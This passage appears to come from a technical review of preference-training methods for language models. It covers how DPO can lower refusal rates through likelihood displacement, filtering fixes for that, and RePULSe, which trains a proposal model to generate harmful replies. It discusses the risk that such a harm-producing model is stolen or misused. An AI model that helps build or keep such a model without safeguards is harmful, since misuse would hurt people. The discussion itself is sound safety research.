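where the dot stands for the inner product of two vectors. A higher score predicts more displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, prevented the fall in refusals. Adding ordinary supervised training on the preferred replies also prevented it, but careful selection raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%.

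Similar problems occur outside DPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalising wrong answers in GRPO can leave correct answers only slightly more likely than before, or even less likely. Avoiding such penalties altogether may also have drawbacks. According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), lowering the probability of rejected replies may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised training alone.

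RePULSe could cause displacement, lowering the probability of a good refusal along with that of a harmful reply, if the two have similar hidden states. For example, "I can't help you steal a car" shares much of its wording with a reply that explains how to steal one. Reward training can restore the refusal's probability, since the program samples common replies often. It would protect rare good replies less effectively.

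### A model trained to produce harm

Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable RePULSe proposal could cause serious harm if someone released, stole or misused it. They consider the risk small in their own experiments because the models are weak. They observe that the proposal generally produces fewer bad outputs as the trained model improves.

They reply that the method generally creates no new capability, since ordinary reward training with the reward's sign reversed does much the same. This is a good argument against keeping the method secret, but it is less convincing about the proposal itself, because a thief who obtains a finished harmful model doesn't have to pay for its training or know how to train it.

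Users need only the trained model, so a developer can delete the proposal when training ends. A developer who keeps it for the importance sampling suggested earlier has to protect it as carefully as any other dangerous model. During training, people can read a sample of the proposal's outputs to find harmless texts with mistakenly low rewards, then correct the reward model before training suppresses those texts.
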